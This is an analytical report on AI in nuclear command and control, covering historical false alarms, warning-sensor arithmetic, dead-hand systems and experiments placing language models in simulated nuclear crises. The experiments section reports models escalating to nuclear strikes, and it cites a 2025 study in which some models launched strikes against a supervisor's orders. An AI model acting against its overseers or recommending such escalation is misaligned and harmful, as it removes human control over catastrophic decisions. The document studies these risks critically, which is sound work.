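AI used outside the nuclear forces can also affect launch decisions. SIPRI (2025) notes that American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional attacks. If an enemy used AI to plan a cyberattack on those satellites during a conventional war, American leaders might think the enemy was preparing a nuclear strike.

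### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the air defence headquarters in Colorado, at the Pentagon and at other command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Training data that simulated an attack had got into the live warning system. Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not on board. Officers then contacted the satellite and radar stations directly. None had detected a missile, and the alarm was over within minutes.

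The next failure, on 3 June 1980, was caused by a computer chip that cost less than a dollar. To check that the lines worked, the warning centre constantly sent other command posts messages in the same format as an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, and bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers changed without any pattern, different command posts had different totals, and the sensors again showed no missiles. The failure recurred three days later, before engineers had found the fault.

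Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, later described being woken by a night-time phone call warning of 2,200 incoming missiles. He was about to wake the president when he learned in another call that the other warning systems had not detected an attack. Accounts differ on whether this happened in 1979 or 1980.

The most famous false alarm happened in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983. A new satellite system called Oko reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile exhaust. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a malfunction to his superiors. He thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and the ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Petrov could not launch anything himself,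 so nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. Su and colleagues use the case to show the danger of relying on an immature, partly automated system.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a rocket off the coast of Norway that resembled an American submarine missile. The rocket carried instruments for studying the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews. The alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin, whose officers activated his nuclear briefcase. After tracking the rocket for several minutes, they could see that it was not heading for Russia. Historians disagree about how close Yeltsin came to a decision, and some think the danger was small.

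Only the 1983 false alarm came from a sensor failure. In 1979 and 1980 the satellites and radars worked, but false data entered the system after their signals had been combined. Officers resolved those alarms by bypassing the central computers and asking the stations what they had detected, so extra satellites would not have helped. In 1995 the radar correctly detected a rocket, but the crew had not received Norway's letter announcing the launch.

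### Why one alarm proves so little

Even a very good warning system produces mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose that a real attack happens on one day in 1,000,000, or about once in 2,700 years. A warning channel, such as a set of satellites, detects 99.9 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. These numbers are invented, but most engineers would consider such a system very good.

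Over a million days, this channel would produce about one correct alarm and 100 false ones. When it gives an alarm, the chance of a real attack is therefore about 1 in 101, or 1 per cent:

0.999 × 0.000001 ÷ (0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.01

An alarm is far more reliable when a second channel with the same error rates confirms it, provided that the two channels' false alarms are independent. The chance that both give a false alarm on the same day is then 1 in 10,000 times 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 100 million. A real attack is about 100 times more likely than that, so when both channels report an attack, the report is correct about 99 per cent of the time.

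If the two channels have the same underlying fault, whatever sets off the first also sets off the second, so the second alarm adds no evidence of an attack. The chance of an attack is still about 1 per cent, even though the president now has two reports.

| Alarms | Chance that an attack is under way |
|---|---|
| One channel | About 1% |
| Two channels with independent faults | About 99% |
| Two channels, 1 in 100 false alarms from a shared fault | About 50% |
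| Two channels, 1 in 10 false alarms from a shared fault | About 9% |
| Two channels, every false alarm from a shared fault | About 1% |

The middle rows matter most in practice because real systems are rarely fully independent or identical. If one in 100 false alarms has a cause that affects both channels, an overlap engineers could easily miss, the chance of an attack falls from 99 per cent to about 50 per cent.

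The calculation also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack on a given day might be 1 in 1,000, a single alarm from the same channel would be correct about 91 per cent of the time. A president would have good reason to take it seriously, so this is when a false alarm would be most dangerous. The autumn of 1983 was such a tense period, which makes Petrov's report more impressive.

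### Shared software and the officer who approves

The American system relies on two kinds of sensor for this reason. Satellites detect heat and radars detect reflected radio waves, so clouds that cause a false alarm in one are unlikely to cause one in the other. The sensors are no longer independent checks if the same program interprets both signals. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN* mentions a single command system that already fuses the data from the ground and space sensors. A bug in that system could cause a false alarm, as training data did in 1979.

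Machine learning can also introduce shared faults that are harder to see. No country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train their models largely on test launches and simulations. Su and colleagues raise the related problem that there have been too few nuclear crises to train decision-support software on. Two companies could write separate programs for the satellites and the radars but train them on the same simulated attacks. If those simulations left out scientific rockets, both programs might mistake a rocket like the Norwegian one of 1995 for a missile, even though the Pentagon would nominally have two independent channels.

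For the same reason, it may do little good to have a human approve the machine's assessment. An officer who sees only the software's conclusion, perhaps with a confidence score of 98 per cent, cannot tell when it is wrong. If he approves every alarm, the chance that an alarm he passes on is real stays at 1 per cent. If he has his own evidence and uses it to stop nine out of ten false alarms while passing on every real attack, the chance rises to about 9 per cent, but he still passes on about ten false alarms for every real one. Automation bias and extreme time pressure would probably make him stop fewer.

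The officers who stopped the earlier alarms could draw on information that the computers did not have. In 1979 they could phone the radar stations. Petrov knew that his system was new, and he had his own idea of what an American attack would look like. If a future system replaced the separate reports with a single score to save the president time, people would lose much of the information they could use to challenge it.

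Something similar seems to have happened in 2026 outside the nuclear chain. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, citing the Pentagon, says US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship after an AI-assisted intelligence report falsely claimed it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. A defence expert told the Daily Caller News Foundation that, according to public reports, an analyst had apparently used a chatbot to help write the intelligence report. The details need better confirmation, but the case shows how a machine's error can reach a commander in an ordinary intelligence report that a person has already approved.

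### Could better software prevent false alarms?

In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain brings opportunities as well as risks. A serious argument for the opportunities is that AI could make alarms more reliable. If a better program cut the false alarms in the example from one day in 10,000 to one in a million, while still detecting 99.9 per cent of attacks, the chance that an alarm signalled a real attack would rise from 1 to about 50 per cent.

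Software might also have helped in the past. A program could have compared the satellite images of 1983 with the angle of the sun. A database would have been enough to match the rocket of 1995 to Norway's letter, if someone had entered the letter. AI could also provide an extra source of warning if it used evidence that the satellites and radars lack, such as the movements of bombers and submarines before an attack. Correll told the Senate committee that unconventional sensors could make warnings more accurate.

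It is hard to prove that such a program works. A program that raised a false alarm on one day in a million would average about 2,700 years between false alarms, so no test in normal use could confirm that rate. Engineers can replay decades of stored sensor data, which is a good test against clouds and known rockets but a poor one against a new kind of missile or an enemy who imitates an attack. Making the program less likely to report an attack would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss more real attacks. Su and colleagues note that the fear of missing an attack may push states to automate even more.

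The same AI software would be safer if it were used only to look for signs that an alarm is false, such as an innocent explanation or a contradiction in the data, because its mistakes would be less likely to start a war. It could still mistake a real attack for a false alarm. For the United States, this would be a smaller disaster than launching on a false alarm, because the surviving submarines could still retaliate.

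AI might also give leaders more time. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study requested by Congress, recommended better ways to recognise an attack before missiles leave the ground. Officials could then prepare options and gather advisers hours earlier. But early signs are more ambiguous than the exhaust of a launched missile. A country may move its bombers because it is planning an attack or because it fears one. Chambers and colleagues also point out that more time does not help by itself if advisers suffer from groupthink or too much information.

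They still advised the Pentagon to keep the option of launching quickly, because it makes an attack less attractive to an enemy. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics say that without this option a president would have to wait for clearer information. Defenders reply that a president can already wait, and that none is likely to mistake an ambiguous warning for an all-out attack. The Cold War alarms partly support the defenders, since none led to a launch. But removing the option would prevent a hasty launch even if every sensor and program failed at once, which better software cannot guarantee.

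AI that gives one side more time to decide may leave the other with less. According to Al Bayan's summary of the New York Times report, which drew on more than 100 Chinese studies, Chinese researchers fear that American AI could find and destroy China's missiles so quickly that Beijing's time to decide would shrink from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. The 90-second figure reflects their fears, not a measured capability. Some of them also warn that commanders could trust automated assessments too much in a crisis, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. If China's leaders believed they had only 90 seconds, they would be unlikely to wait for another, independent sensor to confirm the first alarm.

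## Dead hand systems and the logic of automatic retaliation

Leaders feel pressure to launch quickly partly because an attack might kill them or cut them off from their forces before they can respond. A dead hand system is supposed to relieve that pressure by ensuring fully or partly automatic nuclear retaliation after the leaders are dead or out of contact. The Soviet Union built the best-known example, Perimeter, in the 1980s. Some insiders say it made accidental nuclear war less likely.

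### How Perimeter works

Most public knowledge of Perimeter comes from two men. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel, later spoke about it in detail. The journalist David Hoffman told the story in *The Dead Hand* (2009), a book named after the system's nickname.

Perimeter is largely dormant in peacetime. A leader who expects an attack can activate it and leave the decision to retaliate to a duty crew. An account on Daily Kos (2009), which closely matches Hoffman's, places three or four officers in a concrete globe deep under a small town outside Moscow. They work through a checklist:

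1. Has the leadership switched the system on?
2. Has the crew lost all contact with the Kremlin and the military commanders?
3. Do seismic and other sensors show nuclear explosions?

If all three answers are yes, the officers may retaliate. Since the attack may have destroyed the usual radio stations and cables, they launch command rockets, which carry transmitters instead of warheads. The rockets broadcast the launch order and unlock codes for 20 to 50 minutes as they fly over the missile fields, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a book chapter from the independent research project Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. Missiles in surviving silos can then launch without any action by their crews.

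On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. Blair identified the first as a command rocket. A radio station near Moscow had ordered its launch from the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the launch order from space to the second missile, in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

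### Did people stay in the chain?

Perimeter certainly exists. According to Ryabikhin's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019), the Russian defence ministry's website gives 1986 as the year it entered service, and the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces confirmed in 2011 that it was still on duty. The dispute is about how much its crew decides.

In Blair's account, a small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures" and everything else is automatic. Electronic devices detect the loss of contact and the explosions, then compose and send the launch order. Yarynich replied in the same newspaper with "The Doomsday Machine's Safety Catch". Reiner and Wehsener (2019) also write in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control* that humans were to be fully involved.

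The Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces chapter suggests where the confusion may come from. The original plan was for the command rockets to launch automatically unless someone sent a stop order in time. The Soviet authorities rejected this plan because they might have been unable to stop the countdown, and they apparently never deployed it. The chapter is probably the best account available, but it is not an independent check because it relies mainly on a later book by Blair and on Yarynich's own writings.

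Full automation would not have been out of character for Soviet engineers. Ryabikhin writes that the designers of the Oko warning satellites removed a channel that let an operator assess the pictures by eye. They argued that top specialists had written the algorithm, while an operator had less training and could be swayed by emotion.

The two versions of Perimeter differ less than they seem to, because a crew that has to complete mechanical steps can also refuse to. In Blair's version, however, the crew is not invited to use judgement. In both versions, the safeguard depends on a few officers who have lost contact with everyone they could ask. Interviewed for *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009), Yarynich himself could not say whether he would have pressed the button. That doubt makes a mistaken launch less likely, but it also makes retaliation less certain.

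Little is known about Perimeter's present condition. In 2009, *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (ABC News) quoted a description of it as still in place but on lower alert. Viktor Yesin, a former commander of the rocket forces, later said it was working and had been improved, in an interview cited in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019). *Putin Announces Nuclear Attack Proof Command Post* (The Moscow Times, 2020) reported that Vladimir Putin spoke in November 2020 of a command post able to withstand a nuclear attack. None of these statements reveals who can activate Perimeter today or what its crew is allowed to decide. Ryabikhin also mentions a claim that Perimeter's central software uses AI, but calls the claim unconfirmed.

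### American and British alternatives

The United States also had command rockets. Its Emergency Rocket Communications System, which it retired in 1991, used missiles carrying radio transmitters to broadcast launch orders. Reiner and Wehsener note that the Americans never built it into an automatic system because they feared accidents.

American arrangements for retaliation relied more on people than Perimeter did. According to Blair, American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These are almost the same conditions as Perimeter's. Such arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, and in 1993 Blair presumed that they still did.

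In Britain, a new prime minister writes letters of instruction to the commanders of the country's missile submarines. A commander opens the letter only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government. The prime minister may instruct him to retaliate or not to. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office, so nobody else learns what the instructions were.

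| System | What leaders settle in advance | Who acts when they are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Perimeter, in most accounts | Whether to activate it | A duty crew, after checking three conditions |
| Perimeter, in Blair's account | Whether to activate it | Machines, with a crew for mechanical steps |
| US command rockets | Nothing by themselves | A surviving commander who gives the order |
| US delegation to commanders | Who may retaliate, and when | Those commanders |
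| British letters | Whether to retaliate | A submarine commander |

The British method has a large advantage over a bunker near Moscow because it allows more time. A submarine at sea is hard to find, so its commander can listen for signs of life from home for hours or days. A false alarm would be over long before he opened the safe. The drawback is that his crew must be physically able to launch without a code from London.

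### How certain retaliation could prevent a mistake

Yarynich and another Russian source, Zheleznyakov, said that the Soviet Union built Perimeter to restrain its own leaders. Zheleznyakov said it was meant "to cool down all these hotheads" (Thompson's article, quoted in Warfare Sims' *Perimeter, again*).

If radar operators report incoming missiles and a general tells the Soviet leader to launch now or lose the chance, the leader can switch on Perimeter and wait. The crew will retaliate if the attack is real, even if he dies, but won't launch if the alarm is false, because no warheads will have exploded.

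The reasoning is sound but incomplete, because Perimeter protects the order to launch, not the missiles. A country can safely wait only if it also has enough mobile missiles or submarines that would survive the first strike.

In the 1970s, the Soviet Union started a large programme to make launch on warning possible, and this remained one of its main options, according to *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*. That does not disprove Yarynich's claim that Perimeter had a calming effect, because a leader with both options could still choose to wait. But the evidence for this effect is what insiders said about the system's purpose, and there is no known case of a leader holding back because he had Perimeter.

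### When a dead hand lowers the risk

A dead hand can also start a war by itself, so its calming effect has to outweigh that danger. The following numbers are invented. Suppose a serious false alarm has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, and that leaders without a dead hand would launch by mistake in 5 per cent of such alarms. Suppose also that the system would cut this to 1 per cent. The reduction in risk is then:

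0.02 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.0008

The system therefore lowers the total risk only if its own chance of wrongly triggering is below 8 in 10,000 a year.

| Wrong triggering per year | Total risk of a mistaken launch per year | Compared with no dead hand |
|---|---|---|
| No dead hand | 10 in 10,000 | – |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | Much safer |
| 8 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 | No difference |
| 20 in 10,000 | 22 in 10,000 | More than twice as dangerous |

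The limit is stricter if the benefit is smaller. If the system only cut mistaken launches from 5 to 4 per cent of alarms, it would have to trigger wrongly fewer than twice in 10,000 years. The limit would be the same if the system had its original calming effect but was switched on during only one alarm in four.

Perimeter's checklist seems able to meet such a limit easily. Suppose leaders activate it in one year out of 20, contact fails by mistake in 10 per cent of those cases, the sensors wrongly report an explosion during 1 per cent of those failures, and the crew launches in half of those cases. The yearly risk is then 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 1 in 40,000.

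But a shared cause would make this estimate too low, as it does with warning sensors. The cause might be a faulty computer or a real explosion. Slate asked whether an accidental or terrorist nuclear blast might set off the system. If such shared causes had a 4 per cent chance of occurring while Perimeter was active, they would add 0.05 × 0.04 × 0.5, or 10 in 10,000, to the risk, which is above the limit.

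Contact can fail without an attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* describes how Russia's central command system, when in poor repair, periodically went into a mode in which it could not send orders.

### Why nobody can measure the error rate

A dead hand would have to run for about 3,700 years without an accident before engineers could be 95 per cent confident that it met the limit of 8 in 10,000 a year. Perimeter's record of roughly 40 years rules out only error rates above about 7 per cent a year, which is some 90 times the limit. Even this overstates the evidence, because the calculation treats the system as active the whole time.

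Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* says that no current model can simulate the whole nuclear command system during a real crisis. Slides from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NC3 Is There a Ghost in the Machine* (2018) warn that too many sensors can make both false alarms and missed attacks more likely, because the sensors may contradict one another and complicate data processing.

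Nobody can measure how often leaders would launch in a false alarm, or how much a dead hand would calm them, so the arithmetic does not prove that Perimeter was dangerous. But it does show that supporters have to defend two claims with little evidence behind them, that the calming effect is large and that the system's error rate is very small.

### Secrecy and deception

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (2026) explains that deterrence depends on an enemy's belief that retaliation will follow in any circumstances. A dead hand cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know it exists. The central joke of the film *Dr. Strangelove* is that the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but fails to announce it in time.

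The real Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret too. ABC News reported that when Thompson described it to James Woolsey, a former CIA director, Woolsey hoped that "the Soviets were more sensible than that". Blair, however, says that US officials had confirmed key details to him. Lowther and McGiffin claim, without citing a source, that once Washington learned of the system, it signalled that it would not target the Soviet leadership directly. If they are right, Perimeter began to deter the Americans only after they found out about it.

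Secrecy makes more sense if the system was meant mainly to reassure Soviet generals in Moscow, because it could do that without Americans knowing about it. The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes Thompson's other explanation, that Soviet officials feared the United States would disable the system if it found out about it. According to Thompson, Yarynich came to think that Perimeter might deter future enemies if Russia publicised it.

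An attacker who knew how the system worked would most likely try to stop it from activating. The attacker could imitate the signals that show the leaders are alive, so the crew would keep waiting for orders after the leaders had died. Killing the leaders with conventional weapons would give the sensors no nuclear explosion to detect. Few attackers would want to trigger a dead hand aimed at themselves, but a third country or a terrorist group might.

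An enemy could also trigger Perimeter without meaning to. If it dropped one nuclear bomb on a remote air base and jammed military radio links across the country, all three conditions might be met while the leaders were still alive and wanted a limited response. The Russian defence ministry describes Perimeter as a system for massive retaliation, so the crew could turn a limited nuclear war into an unlimited one.

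A government can reduce the conflict between deterrence and secrecy by announcing that a system exists and hiding how it works. Britain does this with its letters of last resort. With a machine, however, hiding the details also prevents outside experts from finding its faults.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019, Lowther and McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, proposed a dead hand for the United States. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president with at most six minutes to respond. Their proposed AI system would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved in advance and direct the forces. They also considered three other remedies: forces better able to survive a first strike, a policy of striking first when an attack seemed imminent, and American missiles close enough to rivals to put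 them under the same time pressure. They admitted that AI's failures were "numerous" and said the choice of remedy was not their main concern.

Perimeter might be safer than a hurried president because it waits for explosions. Despite its name, the proposed system would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons without waiting for explosions, so it would automate launch on warning. In the invented example, it would reduce the risk only if it launched in fewer than 5 per cent of serious false alarms.

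Replying a few weeks later in *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) denied that the new weapons had changed much. Russia's Avangard glider is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile over a long distance, which gives a president more time. Submarines could already fire cruise missiles at Washington during the Cold War. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* rejects the proposal but, unlike O'Brien, accepts that the time to decide has shrunk.

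Faster software does little to counter stealthy missiles. An AI system cannot respond to a launch that the sensors miss, and if the sensors detect a missile but cannot track it, the software can only estimate where it is going. These weapons give a government a better reason to make sure it can retaliate after an explosion than to automate its response to a warning.

O'Brien also expects an enemy to flood sensors with false data before a crisis, then attack them and the communications links once fighting starts. He would rather give American submarines letters like the British ones, or let the president's aircraft refuel in flight. In *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), Michael Horowitz argues that a country that can always strike back does not need to match every gain in missile speed.

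Lowther and McGiffin correctly object that a second strike means accepting a first one, with many American deaths. But an automatic launch would not save those people, because the missiles aimed at them would already be in the air. Its advantage would have to come from deterring the attack.

Reiner and Wehsener wanted a more technical debate about which parts of the command system could use AI safely. They identified 99 of its components from public sources, and experts they interviewed thought about 39 per cent of those could plausibly use deep learning. Using it in these components would not create a dead hand, but Reiner and Wehsener asked how errors might build up when many such components feed information to one another.

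### Manual and automatic modes

*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks five years after the two authors' first article, renewed their proposal with more detail and safeguards. After an election, the president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up the analysis of warning data and show the president the chosen response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would authorise that response itself. A president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the adversary, which answers the objection about secrecy.

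Several algorithms of different design would also have to agree before passing on an assessment, and people would step in if the algorithms disagreed. This would catch some errors, but not those that all the algorithms share. An attacker could also confuse one algorithm to force the decision back to people, which would restore the delay that the system is meant to remove.

The authors say their design avoids giving AI the authority to decide. That claim is hard to accept for the automatic mode, in which the president would have chosen the responses beforehand, but software would determine whether an attack was under way and which scenario it most resembled. Even an attack that nobody had foreseen would trigger the closest prepared response.

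In manual mode a person decides, but automation bias could weaken that human check. Field describes a study of pilots who said they would never trust an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In simulations they trusted it anyway, and afterwards told the researchers that there had been other evidence when there had not. A president with a few minutes to decide and a recommended option on the screen might trust the recommendation too, especially if he had chosen that option himself two years earlier.

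The authors make a stronger case about preparation. They write that presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises and would face the decision without ever having practised it. But a president could join those exercises and think through the possible responses in peacetime even if there were no automatic mode.

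## What experiments show about AI advice in simulated crises

Researchers have put large language models, the programs behind chatbots, into simulated nuclear crises to find out what AI would advise leaders to do. Other experiments test how much people trust such advice.

### Twenty-one games between three models

The best-known experiment, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital.

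The models received descriptions of the options but not their scores. Returning to the pre-crisis lines scored 0, all-out conventional war 100, a nuclear strike on one military target 450, and an attack on the capital and other cities 1,000. Payne counted any move of 450 or more as "tactical" nuclear use, and at least one player reached that score in 95 per cent of the games. No player chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing.

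The 95 per cent figure spread quickly in several versions. King's College London's press release, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, opens by saying that the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of scenarios. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, writes that they "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". But the figure is the share of games in which at least one move reached 450, and an average game had about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 9 per cent chance of reaching 450, about 95 per cent of games that long would include at least one such move.

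Some moves at or above the 450 threshold are also not nuclear use. The options at 850 and 950 are threats to destroy cities, and Claude reached exactly 850 ten times but never went further. Players could also escalate accidentally. Whenever a player made a nuclear-level move, even a threat, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace it with a move up to three steps higher. A player that chose only to move nuclear weapons forward could therefore end up at 450. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 accidents and objects that the totals include them. GPT-5.2 reached 1,000 twice, both times by accident, after choosing 950 and 725, while Gemini made the only deliberate all-out attack.

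These problems make the 95 per cent figure unreliable, but the models did choose nuclear strikes. GPT-5.2's move at 725, for example, was a series of tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets".

The rules gave the models good reason to escalate. After each turn, the player with the higher-scoring move generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the scores, and a large enough lead won the game. Mutual destruction occurred only if both players chose the all-out attack in the same turn. The instructions also encouraged escalation by saying in one scenario that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction", and in another that the players would lose their allies if they backed down. A person who wanted to win this game would probably have escalated too. Payne had no human players, so his results cannot support the New York Post headline,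 which Singer calls accurate, that AI models are more willing than humans to start a nuclear war.

Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 moves at any nuclear level. For moves at level 450 or above, Payne gives the rate as 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent in another. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) wrongly applies the 25 per cent figure to nuclear use alone.

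### What a deadline did to GPT-5.2

GPT-5.2 reached 450 in 17 per cent of the games without a deadline and in all the games with one. It lost every open-ended game against the other two models but won six of the eight deadline games. The deadline games also had more alarming stories, such as a coup or an expected nuclear attack, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the stories from that of the deadline.

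One game suggests that the deadline mattered by itself. GPT-5.2 and Claude were competing for mineral deposits, and whoever held more territory after turn 15 would get them all. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, though nobody had threatened its country's survival. It called a nuclear strike "extremely dangerous", but the alternative was certain defeat, so it struck and won.

### The same question five times

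*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models without an opponent or scoring. Researchers from CSIS and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios, about half on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They varied the country and the wording, and asked each model every question five times with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers.

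In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat of conventional or nuclear force, or the use of either. Every model recommended using nuclear force in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model. The frequency of these recommendations is worrying if threats provoke escalation as often in reality as they did in Payne's games, but nobody knows whether they do.

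The models often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. A model's five answers all agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser who asked only once would not see this inconsistency. Jensen and colleagues ran the models at a setting that allows some randomness. A stricter setting would probably make the answers more repeatable, but it would not improve the advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

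The country asking for advice affected the answers more than the wording did. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea, compared with 10 per cent for the United States in the same situations. The difference may reflect bias, or it may reflect the countries' real policies. In a smaller sample, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

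Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike had less effect. The largest increase was 8 percentage points, for DeepSeek. GPT-5.2's increase was 4 points, far smaller than the change in its behaviour under Payne's deadlines. The two designs differ too much for a firm conclusion, but alarming language may affect a model less than a rule that makes a restrained player lose.

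To check whether their list of options had distorted the results, Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice. The models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and 14 of 24 arms control answers. All 14 of those arms control answers proposed cooperating under certain conditions, which the original list did not offer. In the main experiment, GLM and Gemini had refused to cooperate in about 70 per cent of arms control answers, and some of those refusals may have occurred because the only choices were "yes" and "no".

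### Reasoning in Japanese

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models on one decision. Two invented countries compete for a resource, and only the model's side has nuclear weapons. After nine fixed rounds, the model chooses the last move. Launching always wins, with no retaliation, and the instructions never mention civilians or morality. Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

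Five of the nine models launched in most runs under every condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more hesitant. When its side was already winning and had no need to launch, it did so in 40 per cent of runs in English and never in Japanese. Touchent then told the model which language to reason in, with 30 runs for each combination:

| Language of the prompt | Launches when reasoning in English | Launches when reasoning in Japanese |
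|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese | 80% | 7% |

The language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the question. Telling Claude to write all its analysis in English also raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent, even though it would presumably have used English anyway. An official who added such a line to a military system's instructions would probably not expect it to change the system's advice on nuclear weapons.

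Touchent suggests that Japanese texts associate nuclear weapons with their victims, a plausible but untested explanation. In Japanese the model often wrote about "moral cost" or millions of lives, although it never mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki. Other languages did not reliably produce restraint. In the same scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53 per cent of runs in English, 13 per cent in Japanese and 100 per cent in French and Portuguese.

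### One model in three experiments

GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, so its results show how much depends on the design.

| Experiment | Task | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Up to 40 turns against another player | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | 12 to 20 turns, with the winner decided at the end | 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | One choice from five options | Under 2% of answers |
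| Touchent, in English | Last move of a game that a launch always wins | 100% of runs |

The first two rows use Payne's broad definition, and in some of those games GPT-5.2 went no further than a threat. Even so, the same model looks almost harmless in one experiment and ready to launch every time in another. All three experiments used models from early 2026 or before, which developers have been replacing quickly, and none directly replicates another.

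### What the first studies found

Early experiments suggested that AI advice in crises could be unstable. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had models run invented countries that could trade, negotiate, arm themselves or attack. According to a summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most models occasionally made a sudden violent or nuclear move. Except for GPT-4, the models did little to reduce tensions, even when unprovoked. The same summary describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models that found similar results despite better reasoning, including nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

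*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts, which Payne's study did not do. Both groups played the same two-move war game about a crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the rest, the models' aggressiveness varied by model and by whether the researchers had the model simulate a discussion among the players or only state their decision. The simulated discussions contained little real argument, and giving the imaginary players different backgrounds had no meaningful effect. Payne's summary that the models were "significantly more aggressive" than the experts oversimplifies these findings.

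Later work has confirmed that models differ from one another and react to small changes in the question, but the pattern by country has changed. An earlier CSIS test of general foreign policy advice, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), found that models often gave less escalatory advice to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. In the 2026 nuclear scenarios, the United States received the fewest nuclear recommendations. Because the questions and models were different, it is unclear whether the bias has shifted or was never stable.

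### The people who receive the advice

Bad advice does harm only if someone follows it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) contrasts automation bias with an opposite tendency, in which people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise. To see who shows each tendency, Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with help from a human or an AI aid.

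Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty and whether the aid was described as more or less competent also affected the results. These findings raise the concern that a short introductory course may leave officers worse prepared than no course, but the experiment compared people who already had different backgrounds, so it does not show what a course would do.

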